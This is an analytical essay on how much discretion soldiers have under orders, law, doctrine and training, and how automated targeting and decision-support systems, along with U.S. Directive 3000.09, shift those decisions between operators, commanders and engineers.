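# Individual discretion in military organisations and how automation changes what operators can decide

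## What military discretion is and what it requires

Military discretion is the freedom of members of an armed force to choose between courses of action within the rules and orders that bind them. Armed forces restrict it more tightly than most organisations. They train recruits to obey quickly, treat disobedience as an offence and write rules for when soldiers may use force. They also rely on discretion, because no commander can foresee everything that a patrol or a radar crew will meet, and because soldiers are legally expected to refuse some orders. Armed forces now delegate some of these judgments to computers, which sort intelligence, rank threats and, in some weapons, select the target.

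### Rank, orders and training

In an army's chain of command, each person takes orders from an immediate superior and is responsible for the people below. Privates are at the bottom. Non-commissioned officers, such as corporals and sergeants, usually started as privates; they lead small groups, teach recruits and enforce discipline. Officers, from lieutenants up to generals, plan operations and command units under a commission, a formal grant of authority from the state. In a typical platoon of about thirty soldiers, a young lieutenant is in command. The deputy is an older sergeant, who has a lower rank but often far more experience.

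In armies, discretion grows with rank. LibreTexts' *The Ethics Surrounding Discretion*, a textbook chapter on policing, notes that a general has far more discretion than a low-ranking soldier, whereas a newly qualified patrol officer exercises more than the chief of police.

Basic training is the first weeks or months of service, in which instructors teach civilians drill, fitness, weapons handling and the habit of prompt obedience. Some of it is rote, such as the eleven standing orders for sentries that recruits to the US Navy and Marine Corps must learn word for word and recite on demand. In *Street-level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the drill sergeant as his example of someone who gets results without knowing anything about his recruits' state of mind or background. Lipsky was contrasting the sergeant with teachers and police officers, who have to respond to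 individual cases, so the passage is better evidence of how outsiders picture military training than of what happens in it.

Rules of engagement state when and how deployed soldiers may use force. Soldiers often carry a short version on a card. These rules are guidance in some countries and lawful commands in others. They normally rule out certain measures without prescribing how to achieve a result, so even a strict set leaves the soldier some decisions to make.

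### Discretion, agency and the sense of agency

Students of public administration most often quote the definition by the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote in 1969 that officials have discretion wherever the effective limits on their power leave them "free to make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction". Because Davis included inaction, a soldier who holds fire exercises discretion as much as one who fires. Davis also referred to effective limits, which may differ from those in the written rules.

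Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, reviewed how lawyers, economists, sociologists and political scientists use the word "discretion" and found that they mean different things by it. One strand of the literature separates discretion in law, an officially recognised right to decide, from discretion in fact, which a person may have because nobody exercises effective control. The military versions are delegated discretion, meaning choices that an order, rule or doctrine deliberately leaves to the soldier, and practical discretion, meaning choices a soldier can make because nobody can check or prevent them. A lieutenant ordered to secure a bridge by whatever route she prefers has delegated discretion over the route. A sentry who skips half of a night patrol that no one inspects has practical discretion.

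Hupe also distinguishes between the freedom that a rule maker grants and the use that people make of it. An army could write wide discretion into its doctrine but train soldiers who never use it, and someone who read only the doctrine would not know this.

Discretion comes with a position, while agency is a person's capacity to act on their own judgment. An operator (someone who runs or supervises a weapon, sensor or targeting system) may have wide discretion but be too exhausted to exercise much agency. A conscript who refuses a direct order shows a good deal of agency, even though they have no discretion to refuse unless the law grants it.

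Psychologists mostly study something different, the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an action and its results. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, describe an influential view that this feeling arises after the event and is stronger the more closely the result matches what the person predicted. If that is right, an operator who presses a button on a computer's advice and sees the missile leave as expected could feel fully in control, even though she contributed nothing to the choice of target. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* criticises the research for focusing on bodily movements and their effects much more than on control over the decision. Laboratory findings about the sense of agency therefore do not yet establish who made a decision.

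### Permission, information and time

A soldier has a real choice only with permission to choose, information about the situation, and time to use that information. In air defence, for example, a lieutenant might sit in the control station of a Patriot battery, an American unit that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Her radar has picked up an aircraft, and the system has labelled it "unknown". She can fire, hold fire, or try to find out more.

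A crew receives permission to fire largely through a weapon control order. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* lists the three NATO orders. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only when under attack or on a formal order.

Suppose the order is weapons hold, and she knows the aircraft is an enemy bomber three minutes away from a neighbouring unit. She has the information and the time to decide, but she may not fire. Self-defence is only a partial exception. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, but whether it extends to defending others depends on further instructions. Conversely, if her superior orders her to engage, she may not hold fire unless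 the law obliges her to refuse.

Soldiers with practical discretion can sometimes act without permission, depending on how easily their superiors can detect it. A rifleman who deliberately aims wide in a firefight is hard to detect. But a Patriot battery records the result of each engagement, so the lieutenant could hardly fire, or decline an order to fire, without her superiors finding out.

In another version of the case, a weapons-free order restores the lieutenant's permission to fire, but she no longer has the information to identify the aircraft. Her screen shows its position, speed and height, but it does not answer the electronic signal that asks it to identify itself, and the link to headquarters is down. An airliner with a broken transponder would look the same as an attacker keeping silent, so although she is free to fire or not, she can only guess which is right.

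The time available limits what the lieutenant can check before she decides. An aircraft 50 kilometres away that flies at 250 metres per second will arrive in 200 seconds. A missile at the same distance and four times the speed will arrive in 50 seconds. If it takes 90 seconds to contact headquarters and compare the track with known flight plans, she has time to do so for the aircraft but not for the missile. These figures are illustrative and overstate the time she has, since her own interceptor also needs time to fly. When she has no time to check, she will follow whatever her standing orders or her equipment prescribe.

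These conditions affect one another. More time can allow a crew to gather more information, and under a weapons-tight order, permission depends on information because the crew may fire only at a confirmed enemy. If the unit accepts a computer's label as confirmation, then when the label on the screen changes from "unknown" to "hostile", the lieutenant gains permission to fire as well as a description of the target.

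The operator also has to take in the information on the screen. Researchers call the result situation awareness. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* summarises the standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels. At the first level, perception, the lieutenant notices the track and sees that it is climbing. At the second, comprehension, she combines the climb with the track's position on a civil air route and concludes that it is probably an airliner that has just taken off. At the third, projection, she foresees that it will pass north of the battery and keep going. A failure at any level can spoil the decision. An operator may read every number on the display and still not know what the numbers mean. People who supervise a machine also tend to respond slowly and poorly when they have to take over from it, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

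### Machines that act, recommend or filter

Automation affects the lieutenant differently depending on which tasks it performs. In an automatic mode, the battery selects the track and launches unless she stops it, so she can only veto the launch, and only in the interval between selection and launch. The Pentagon calls such a weapon "operator-supervised", and academic writers describe the human as "on the loop".

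U.S. policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does, as Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on circumstances, such as the time available to engage. The directive also exempts some supervised weapons, including those that defend occupied bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, from the senior approval that other autonomous weapons need. This gives the machine the most latitude when operators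 have little time to veto its actions. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

A machine that only recommends might label a track hostile, advise the operator to engage and wait for her approval, leaving the decision to launch with her. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a system of this kind. Its software would combine radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports, estimate how probable and how serious a threat is, and show the operator the chain of evidence. A human would have to approve any recommendation that could affect a weapon before it took effect. The approval step preserves the operator's permission to decide, and the display of evidence is meant to keep her informed, but neither gives her more time to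 read the evidence.

The same weapon can be used with an operator who approves each target or one who only supervises, so knowing what the weapon can do is not enough to know what its operator decides. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, who can intervene in a mission that the drone can complete alone. Yet according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that in practice an operator still makes the final call on each target.

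Software that only filters information is the least conspicuous kind. It determines which radar returns become tracks on the screen, or which reports reach an analyst. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces decision-support systems, the general name for software that filters information or recommends actions, back to the 1970s, and describes their main contribution as parsing raw intelligence and assembling a coherent picture from scattered data. The lieutenant keeps full authority over every track she sees, but if the software has discarded a return as a flock of birds, she never gets to make a decision about it. An approval step would not help, because she would have nothing to approve. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only prepares the picture appears to fall outside it.

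None of this has to reduce discretion. A filter that removes real clutter, or a radar that picks up the aircraft at 100 kilometres instead of 50, gives the lieutenant information and time she would otherwise lack.

### Two hypotheses

There are two broad views of how automation affects soldiers' choices. The first, which could be called the executor hypothesis, holds that training and command already have soldiers carrying out other people's decisions, so automation takes little away from them. Lipsky's drill sergeant fits this view. On this view, if an operator would have applied the rule or waited for the order anyway, it hardly matters that software now applies the rule.

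The redirection hypothesis holds that training and command suppress some choices and cultivate others. A recruit loses control over when to sleep and what to wear, and later learns to judge which track to challenge first. Many armies state this as doctrine under the name of mission command, which means telling subordinates the purpose of a task and letting them choose the method. On this view, soldiers have discretion that automation can remove. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) makes a strong version of this argument. It contends that some AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are unfit for use in the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, because the initiative and interpretation that make them attractive are what they take over from people. The argument assumes that people were exercising judgment to begin with, which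 the executor hypothesis denies.

The two views predict different responses when ten trained operators see the same ambiguous track under the same weapons-free order. If the operators are executors, they should respond much alike, and an extra minute or a better display should change little. If training has redirected their discretion, their responses should depend on the evidence and on the time they have to weigh it, and taking either away should change the outcome even though their written permission stays the same. Similar responses alone would not show that the operators are executors, because ten skilled people with good information may agree. The answer may also differ by rank and task, for example between a private on sentry duty and a captain planning a raid.

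No single kind of evidence can test all of this. Law and doctrine establish what soldiers are formally permitted to decide, but contain almost nothing about the discretion they have in practice. Sociologists can observe that discretion by living alongside recruits and units, but only in a few places at a time. Surveys reach far more soldiers, but depend on what they are willing to report about themselves. One well-documented refusal is enough to show that not every soldier is trained into simply carrying out orders, but historians can find only the cases that left records and cannot count the orders that soldiers quietly evaded.

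Experiments are the best means of isolating a cause, because researchers can change the advice or authority that participants face and keep everything else the same. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares how cadets at the US Military Academy and the general public respond to advice from AI. Such experiments are less realistic, however, because no lives are at stake and cadets have not yet commanded in war. Accident inquiries come closest to the lieutenant's situation, since investigators can often reconstruct a crew's orders, what its screens showed and how many seconds it had. But inquiries follow disasters, so they seldom examine crews that rightly overruled their machines. Reporting from current wars covers the newest systems, but it relies on anonymous insiders and on officials with an interest in how much control people appear to have.

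## What law, doctrine and organisation theory leave to the soldier

### The duty to obey and the duty to refuse

Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the American armed forces, wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful order is an offence. Courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks conviction if a judge later finds that it was lawful. The presumption does not cover an order that plainly directs a crime. In its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon tells service members that they must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked.

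A soldier must obey a lawful order and must refuse a clearly criminal one. The law gives her no choice in either case, so the phrase "duty to disobey" suggests more discretion than these rules contain. She must still judge which kind of order she has received.

The difficult orders are those that are unlawful but not obviously so. A soldier who obeys one may later rely on the defence of superior orders, which claims that a person should not be punished for a crime because a superior ordered it. The Allies excluded this defence from the Nuremberg trial of the leading Nazis, although Article 8 of the tribunal's 1945 charter let the judges treat an order as a reason for a lighter sentence. In their 1946 judgment, the judges added that the true test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible", which left some room for a defendant who had acted under threat. The United Nations kept the charter's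 rule when it set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, partly restored the defence of superior orders. Under Article 33, an order excuses a defendant only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes. The lawyer Paola Gaeta argued in 1999 that even this was too generous, because the war crimes in the statute are so grave and so clearly defined that an order to commit one would almost certainly be manifestly unlawful. Defenders of the article reply that the facts may be unclear even when a crime is clearly defined, and that a subordinate often has only his superior's word for them.

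### What the soldier can see

Two trials held by the same German court in Leipzig in 1921 illustrate that answer. Both concerned submarine crews who had attacked British hospital ships. The court acquitted Karl Neumann, who had torpedoed the *Dover Castle* on the orders of the German Admiralty. The Admiralty had told its commanders that the Allies were using hospital ships for military purposes, and the court accepted that Neumann believed this. In the *Llandovery Castle* case, the court convicted two lieutenants who had helped their captain attack survivors in lifeboats, even though they could see that the survivors were defenceless.

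Modern statutes still link guilt to information. Under Germany's Soldiers Act, a subordinate who carries out a criminal order is guilty only if he recognises the crime or it is obvious from the circumstances known to him. American courts-martial ask whether a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that the order was unlawful.

An order to shoot a bound prisoner meets either test, because the soldier can see everything that makes it criminal. An artillery crew usually receives a grid reference. Whether it may lawfully fire depends partly on proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The crew may not know how many civilians are at that spot or what the army would gain by hitting it. The Patriot lieutenant is in a similar position when a superior orders her to engage a track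 that her screen labels "hostile". She still has a duty to refuse an unlawful order, but she has little chance of discovering that an order is unlawful.

Soldiers find it just as hard to recognise when an order is an honest mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Nobody firing had an obvious reason to question an order that agreed with their own reports. Ramos thinks that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, although he opposes letting it make the lethal decision. This is one man's recollection, written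 seventeen years later to support an argument, but it illustrates how machines could also give soldiers grounds they now lack for refusing an order.

### Mission command

Within the limits of the law, doctrine can leave soldiers much to decide. Mission command grew out of Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Reformers then set out to produce officers who could act without waiting for instructions. Helmuth von Moltke, who headed the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, developed the idea for armies too large and dispersed for one person to direct. He held that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted orders to contain only what subordinates could not decide for themselves. German officers liked to repeat the story of a major who excused a blunder by saying he had followed orders. A prince replied that the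 king had made him an officer so that he would know when not to obey.

The US Army adopted mission command in stages from the 1980s. The 2019 edition of ADP 6-0, its main publication on the subject, defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The principles of mission command include mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Soldiers show disciplined initiative when they act within the commander's purpose after the original order no longer fits events.

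Suppose a company commander wants to protect a supply column that will pass south of a river. She could give one of her platoons a detailed instruction:

"Leave at 0500 by the mill road. Put one machine gun on the mill roof and the other behind the embankment. Block the north end of the bridge with two vehicles and stay there until 1800."

Or she could state a purpose:

"Keep enemy vehicles from crossing the river in your sector before 1800, so that the supply column can pass safely to the south."

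When the platoon arrives, the bridge has collapsed and enemy engineers are testing a ford two kilometres upstream. Under the detailed instruction, the lieutenant has to guard a useless bridge or ask for new orders, which he cannot do if his radio has failed. Under the statement of purpose, he can move to the ford at once. His delegated discretion covers the method, but he still may not leave the sector, ignore the deadline or break the rules of engagement. Because he knows about the column, he can also work out that holding the ford is enough and that chasing the engineers northwards would be a mistake.

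Critics say armies profess mission command but practise close control. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) compared the American, British and Israeli armies and found that all three had adopted the doctrine more fully on paper than in practice. Leonard Wong of the US Army War College reported in 2002 that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into the 256 days available each year. Better communications may have increased close control. In 2009 the political scientist P. W. Singer described a four-star general who spent two hours watching drone footage of a compound and then personally chose the size of the bomb to drop on it.

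Defenders reply that close control can be consistent with the doctrine. ADP 6-0 lets commanders decide how closely to control subordinates, and advises more control when a team is new, when the rules of engagement are restrictive or when several units must act in close sequence. Singer's general may have known more than the pilot about who was in the compound and about the political consequences of a mistake. This is a fair defence of particular decisions, but a doctrine compatible with almost any degree of supervision is a poor guide to practice. The defence also does little to answer Wong, whose figures concern routine training at home, where there was no enemy to make close control necessary.

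Air defence is at the controlled end of this range, because an improvising crew could shoot down its own side's aircraft. A finding about missile operators therefore may not hold for infantry lieutenants, even in the same army.

### Three accounts of where discretion goes

Wong's captains could not do everything their superiors required, so they had to choose what to leave out. Lipsky's *Street-level Bureaucracy* (1980) offers a general explanation of such choices. Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare staff face more cases than they can handle properly, under rules that are too numerous, vague or contradictory to settle each one. They cope by developing routines, rationing their attention and sorting people into types. These routines become the policy, whatever the legislature intended, because they are what the public encounters.

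If soldiers resemble Lipsky's officials, their practical discretion should survive heavy regulation. It may even grow as the rules multiply, because soldiers have to choose which ones to neglect. An operator who receives more machine recommendations than she can check would approve most of them by habit and scrutinise only the few that look odd. The theory fits a checkpoint, where soldiers deal with many strangers out of their officers' sight, better than it fits a Patriot battery that records every engagement.

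That difference in visibility is central to the political scientist Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003), which applies the principal-agent model from economics to civil-military relations. In this model, a principal delegates a task to an agent whom it cannot fully observe. Civilian leaders are the principal and the armed forces are the agent. The military is "working" when it does what the civilians would want if they knew everything it knows, and "shirking" when it follows its own preferences. Officers who exaggerate the likely cost of an operation they dislike are shirking, even if they work hard on the estimate.

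Reduced to its simplest form, the model has the agent shirk when

*b > p × c*

where *b* is the benefit of shirking, *p* the probability that the principal detects and punishes it, and *c* the cost of the punishment. Take the sentry who skips half of a night patrol. If skipping it is worth 10 to him and the punishment would cost him 100, he will skip it whenever the chance of punishment is below 10 per cent. A tracking device that raises the chance to 50 per cent raises the expected cost to 50, and he walks the whole route. Machines that record what soldiers do should therefore reduce practical discretion, even if they never recommend anything. They may reduce delegated discretion too, since a superior who can watch events cheaply has less reason to leave decisions to others.

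Feaver's model was meant for presidents and generals, but there are many layers between a president and a sentry, and everyone in the middle is both an agent and a principal. The model also largely leaves out conscience. A sergeant who deliberately aimed high when the government wanted soldiers to fire on a crowd would count as shirking, just like the sentry who stayed in bed.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis concluded instead that computers had moved discretion to the people who turned the statute into code, for example by deciding what should count as income. Their paper, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), drew on Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once decided such cases file by file. Later they filled in forms on a screen, and the software narrowed what they could decide. Finally the computers handled most cases alone. When a camera photographed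 a speeding car, the system identified the owner and issued the fine. The remaining staff mostly built the system, managed it or dealt with the public's questions and complaints.

In a missile battery, the equivalent is the engineer who sets how much evidence the software needs before it changes a track from "unknown" to "hostile". The engineer's threshold affects every crew that uses the software, while a cautious lieutenant affects only the tracks she sees. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to agencies that make standard decisions in very large numbers, so it does not cover a foot patrol. Later scholars, including Aurélien Buffat, have objected that the loss of discretion is not inevitable, because computers can also give front-line staff new information and new ways of using it.

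In armed forces, some of the discretion may go to commanders instead of engineers. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that when events move too fast for anyone to intervene, judgment has to come earlier, in the rules of engagement, the limits placed on the system and the decision to authorise it. Targeting software with adjustable settings lets commanders exercise judgment in advance in this way. In Filler's view, a commander who lets a machine attack certain categories of target within set limits is still responsible for the attacks it carries out. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who answers for a collision that happened while the captain was asleep.

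The comparison works for responsibility but not for discretion. The captain chose her officers and wrote their standing orders, but she made no decision about the ship that hit hers. Filler also recognises that operators may be liable without being able to intervene in practice. An armed force can always name someone answerable for a strike, even if nobody was able to decide against it.

### Directive 3000.09

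The central sentence of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), places an obligation on whoever builds the weapon: "Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems will be designed to allow commanders and operators ..." The earlier *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had the same sentence with "shall" in place of "will".

The sentence protects the operator less than it may seem to. A weapon can be designed to allow judgment that nobody exercises on a given occasion. The words "commanders and operators" also allow the commander to make the important choices beforehand and leave few to the operator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), "judgment" means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

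The definitions depend more on what the operator does than on how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but these may be "specific target groups" as well as individual targets. An operator could therefore choose a column of vehicles and leave the weapon to pick among them.

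Other clauses are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and must include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

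The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. Just Security still treated the update as pending in late July, and the deadline passed on 3 September. No replacement appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is the latest known version. The Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the result, since it must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days but can do so without telling the public. Meanwhile, its plans for autonomous weapons have moved ahead. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for unmanned forces is due to reach initial operational capability by October 2027.

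The memorandum requires AI systems to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon has no explicit instruction to keep or drop the central sentence. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried revision which weakened the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked how the new version would deal with targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

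Members of Congress have tried to fill that gap as well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill that would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, which would bring in some of the software the directive now leaves out. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that a Senate committee's version emphasises human judgment and responsibility while largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one bill required human judgment but did not specify what it would look like.

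### Judgment or control

Many campaigners and governments want a different standard, "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Supporters usually want the person using a weapon to understand how it will behave, know enough about the place where it will strike, and be able to intervene in time. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the American wording reflects the value of human judgment, but complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the wording's ambiguities.

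"Meaningful" human control leaves nearly as much to interpretation as the directive's "appropriate" level of judgment. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres for one hour and attack any vehicle that carries a certain type of radar. She has chosen the area, the period and the kind of target, and that might well be an appropriate level of judgment under the directive. Supporters of meaningful human control would ask what else is in the area, whether her information will still be accurate at the end of the hour, and whether anyone can call the drone back. Some would accept the mission if the answers were satisfactory, while others would insist that a person approve the attack on each vehicle.

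American officials deliberately kept their wording vague. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, they added that the right level of judgment may differ even between functions of the same weapon. In another paper that year, they argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. A strict demand for control at the moment of attack would also raise doubts about ordinary guided missiles, which nobody steers after launch. Supporters of control can reply that a commander may exercise judgment once, hours before the attack, and be unable to intervene when a school bus turns onto the road. The directive's limits on time and area partly answer this objection, but they do not guarantee that anyone will be watching within those limits.

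The choice of phrase matters most to the operator when a commander has already set the limits. Under the American wording, the commander's judgment may be enough, which may leave the operator little to decide. A strict version of meaningful human control would give somebody, probably the operator, the information and time to stop an individual attack. Governments have not settled the matter. On 4 September 2026, as talks in Geneva neared their end, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the 128 states involved could agree even on a document that might lead to international rules.

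Whichever wording prevails will govern what operators may do, which can differ from what they actually do. The Pentagon discloses little about even the formal side of its policy. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not discuss how the review process applied to any particular weapon. Congress now receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but a list of approved weapons would not show how often an operator stopped one. Similarly, Article 33 does not show how many soldiers refuse criminal orders, and ADP 6-0 does not show whether a lieutenant would actually leave the bridge for the ford.

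## Sociologists' observations of basic training and unit life

Lawyers who write about unlawful orders and officers who write about mission command both assume that soldiers can weigh an order and act on their judgement. Some sociologists have argued that basic training leaves few soldiers able to do this. In their account, an army replaces the identities recruits arrive with. A soldier trained in this way could have all the discretion that ADP 6-0 allows and never think of using it. The executor hypothesis depends heavily on that account.

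### Stripping the recruit

The account draws most on the work of the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed a mental hospital in Washington in the mid-1950s. In *Asylums* (1961) he compared the hospital with prisons, monasteries and barracks, and called them all total institutions, meaning places where many people in the same position, cut off from the rest of society, "together lead an enclosed, formally administered round of life". Staff take from new arrivals the clothes, possessions and small daily choices with which people normally show who they are. Goffman called this the mortification of the self. Charles Kirke, a British artillery officer who trained as a social anthropologist, thinks the term "total institution" still roughly fits his own army. He concedes in *Orders is Orders… Aren't They?* that units are less isolated than in Goffman's day, but their members still live and work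 together behind clear boundaries.

Goffman had not studied soldiers himself and drew on other writers. One was Sanford Dornbusch, a former cadet at the United States Coast Guard Academy, who described it in his 1955 article *The Military Academy as an Assimilating Institution*. For two months the academy confined new cadets to the base and kept them from mixing with outsiders. It issued uniforms on the first day, made talk of wealth and family background taboo, and stopped cadets from receiving money from home. Dornbusch argued that the role of cadet had to replace every role the newcomer had played before.

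Armies still use most of these steps. *The Soldier's Blue Book* (2017), the handbook that the US Army's training command (TRADOC) gives to recruits, describes several of them and presents basic training as a course that transforms civilians into soldiers.

Basic training first separates recruits from the people who knew them as a good footballer or as somebody's older brother, so that approval can come only from instructors and other recruits. Recruits also have the same haircut and clothes, and answer every question with "Yes, Drill Sergeant", so wealth and taste no longer show and conduct is nearly all that anyone can judge.

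A recruit has almost nowhere to be alone, and so almost nowhere to go on being his old self. The American recruit's day runs from 5 a.m. to lights out at 9.30 p.m., with one hour of personal time. Recruits may not go anywhere without a "battle buddy", a fellow recruit the Army pairs them with, and cameras cover the hallways and stairwells. The handbook gives protective reasons for this, which may be sincere: buddies should notice signs of suicide, and cameras help staff to identify misconduct.

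Collective punishment makes recruits answer to one another. When a whole platoon loses its evening because of one dirty rifle, the others have a reason to help the owner clean it, or to make his life miserable. Instructors want them to help, but risk provoking bullying. The first of the handbook's "golden rules" forbids recruits to bully or haze one another and tells them to help their teammates.

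Later the institution returns privileges in stages. Goffman noticed that choices a civilian makes without thinking, such as when to light a cigarette or how to take coffee, become rewards for good behaviour inside a total institution. American basic training has three phases, red, white and blue, and recruits earn a unit patch at the end of the first, a marksmanship badge after the second and a black beret after the third. They learn that their standing depends on performance, and each new item replaces part of their civilian identity with a military one.

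Several of these steps bind recruits to each other at least as much as to their superiors, and the two loyalties can conflict. Dornbusch saw this at the academy, where official regulations banned hazing but older cadets taught newcomers a second set of rules, the traditions. When the two conflicted, cadets followed the traditions. Newcomers were therefore learning which regulations to break, even in this classic description of stripping.

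John Hockey found that British infantry recruits made similar distinctions when he studied them for *Squaddies* (1986). *Social Structures in the Regular Combat Arms Units of the British Army* (Kirke, 2002) quotes one of them, who was on the final exercise of his training on the northern moors. The recruit said it was less strict than in barracks and "you can have a laugh with the NCOs out here". He already knew that the same instructors enforced different rules in different places.

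### How far training changes people

If training replaced one self with another, surveys should show a large change. Cobb, Sluss and colleagues (2011), in *Improving the Trainee Socialization Process in Basic Combat Training*, surveyed 1,863 American recruits shortly after arrival, around the midpoint of training and just before graduation. The 1,140 who completed all three surveys rated statements such as "When someone praises the Army, it feels like a personal compliment" from 1 to 5.

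Recruits' identification with the Army rose by 0.16 points in the first half of training and 0.07 in the second. In ordinary basic training, the average rose from about 3.8 to about 4.0. Recruits therefore already had most of their attachment when they arrived, which is unsurprising among volunteers who had on average three relatives with military service. Scores that start so near the top of the scale have limited room to rise, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that training completely replaces a recruit's former self.

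The researchers also measured four styles of behaviour among drill sergeants, including coercion. In ordinary basic training, only one style, knowing the recruits personally, correlated strongly enough with recruits' attitudes to pass the researchers' threshold. This fits badly with Lipsky's picture of a drill sergeant who does not need to know his recruits' state of mind. Recruits who identified with their drill sergeants also came to identify more with the Army, but only if they thought those sergeants lived by the Army's values.

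These are correlations, however, and all the answers came from the recruits themselves, on forms from the Army's research institute. Cobb and colleagues left out the 723 recruits who missed at least one survey, some of whom may have been the least persuaded. The study also had no comparison group of young people who stayed at home, so nobody can tell how much of a change comes from training and how much from being two months older and away from one's parents.

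A comparison group raises a further difficulty, because people who choose the army may differ from others before they join. Suppose that, at school, future soldiers average 3.4 on some trait and their classmates 3.6, and that two years later the averages are 3.5 and 3.8. The final gap is 0.3. Of that, 0.2 existed before anyone put on a uniform, which is selection. Both groups gained at least 0.1, which may just be growing up. Only the remaining 0.1, the amount by which the soldiers gained less, could be an effect of service. (The numbers are invented.)

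*Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) made a comparison of this kind in Germany, where young men then had to do either military or civilian service. The study followed its participants for six years from high school, according to WashU's *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable*. Jackson says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man* that self-selection "makes a researcher's job tough", but that statistical methods give some protection against it.

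Boys who scored lower at school on neuroticism, openness to experience and agreeableness (roughly, how considerate and friendly a person is towards others) were more likely to choose the army. After training, the recruits were also less agreeable than the comparison group, and they remained so five years later. Jackson described the changes as small. Other traits developed similarly in both groups, and the British Psychological Society quotes the researchers' suggestion that the maturity people credit to military training may actually be part of young adulthood.

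Even the difference in agreeableness is ambiguous. Many of the men in civilian service worked in hospitals and care homes, which may have made them more considerate, so the army may not have made anyone less so. As Time noted, the study covered only German men, and selection may work differently in countries without conscription. It is also unclear how a less agreeable soldier would respond to orders. He might find it easier to refuse a superior or to hurt a stranger. Neither survey measured the sense of agency, which experimenters have since studied in Belgian cadets.

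### Bargaining in the ranks

Fieldworkers who followed soldiers into their regiments found that they had a good deal of choice, much of it unofficial. Hockey watched British infantry soldiers in recruit training, in barracks and on operations in Northern Ireland, and called what he saw a "negotiated order". Private soldiers can make their sergeant look incompetent in front of his superiors, even though they cannot give him orders. Sensible sergeants and officers therefore avoid making life harder than necessary, and in return the soldiers do the job properly.

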